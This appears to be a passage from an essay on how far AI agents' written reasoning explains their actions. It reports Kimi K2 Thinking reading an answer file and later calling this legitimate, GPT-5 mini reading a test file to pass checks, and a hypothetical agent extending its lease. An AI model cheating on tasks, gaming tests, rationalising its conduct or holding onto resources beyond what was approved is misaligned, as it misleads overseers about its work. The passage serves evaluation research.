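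A model's account of its actions can also depend on how someone asks for it. A reader's comment on *Why did my model do that* discusses a guessing game in which Kimi K2 Thinking read the file containing the answer. The model called this legitimate 80% of the time when the researchers continued the conversation and asked about its own action, but never when they showed it the same transcript as someone else's. The researchers call this rationalisation, but the commenter doubts that the model was hiding a fixed motive and thinks it reasoned differently in a different context. If so, asking an agent why it kept its token may not reveal what led it to do so.

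Some written reasoning is more informative than this. In *SysAdmin*, GPT-5 mini wrote that it would read a test file to build a program that satisfied the checks, and then it did so. A stated plan followed by matching actions is fairly strong evidence of gaming. The lack of such a plan is much weaker evidence that a model isn't gaming, because it may not write down everything that affects its choice. A model that suspects a test may also choose its words accordingly.

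An agent's reasoning is most useful for suggesting explanations to test. *Model Incrimination* argues that a concerning action alone doesn't establish bad intent, and it begins its investigations by listing possible causes. When DeepSeek R1's reasoning suggested that it had misread its instructions, the researchers changed the instructions to test this. Suppose the coding agent writes, "I'll extend the lease in case the tests fail." A researcher could rerun the session with the tests already passed, and then with approval that takes only a second. If the agent still extends its lease every time, its stated reason doesn't explain its behavior.
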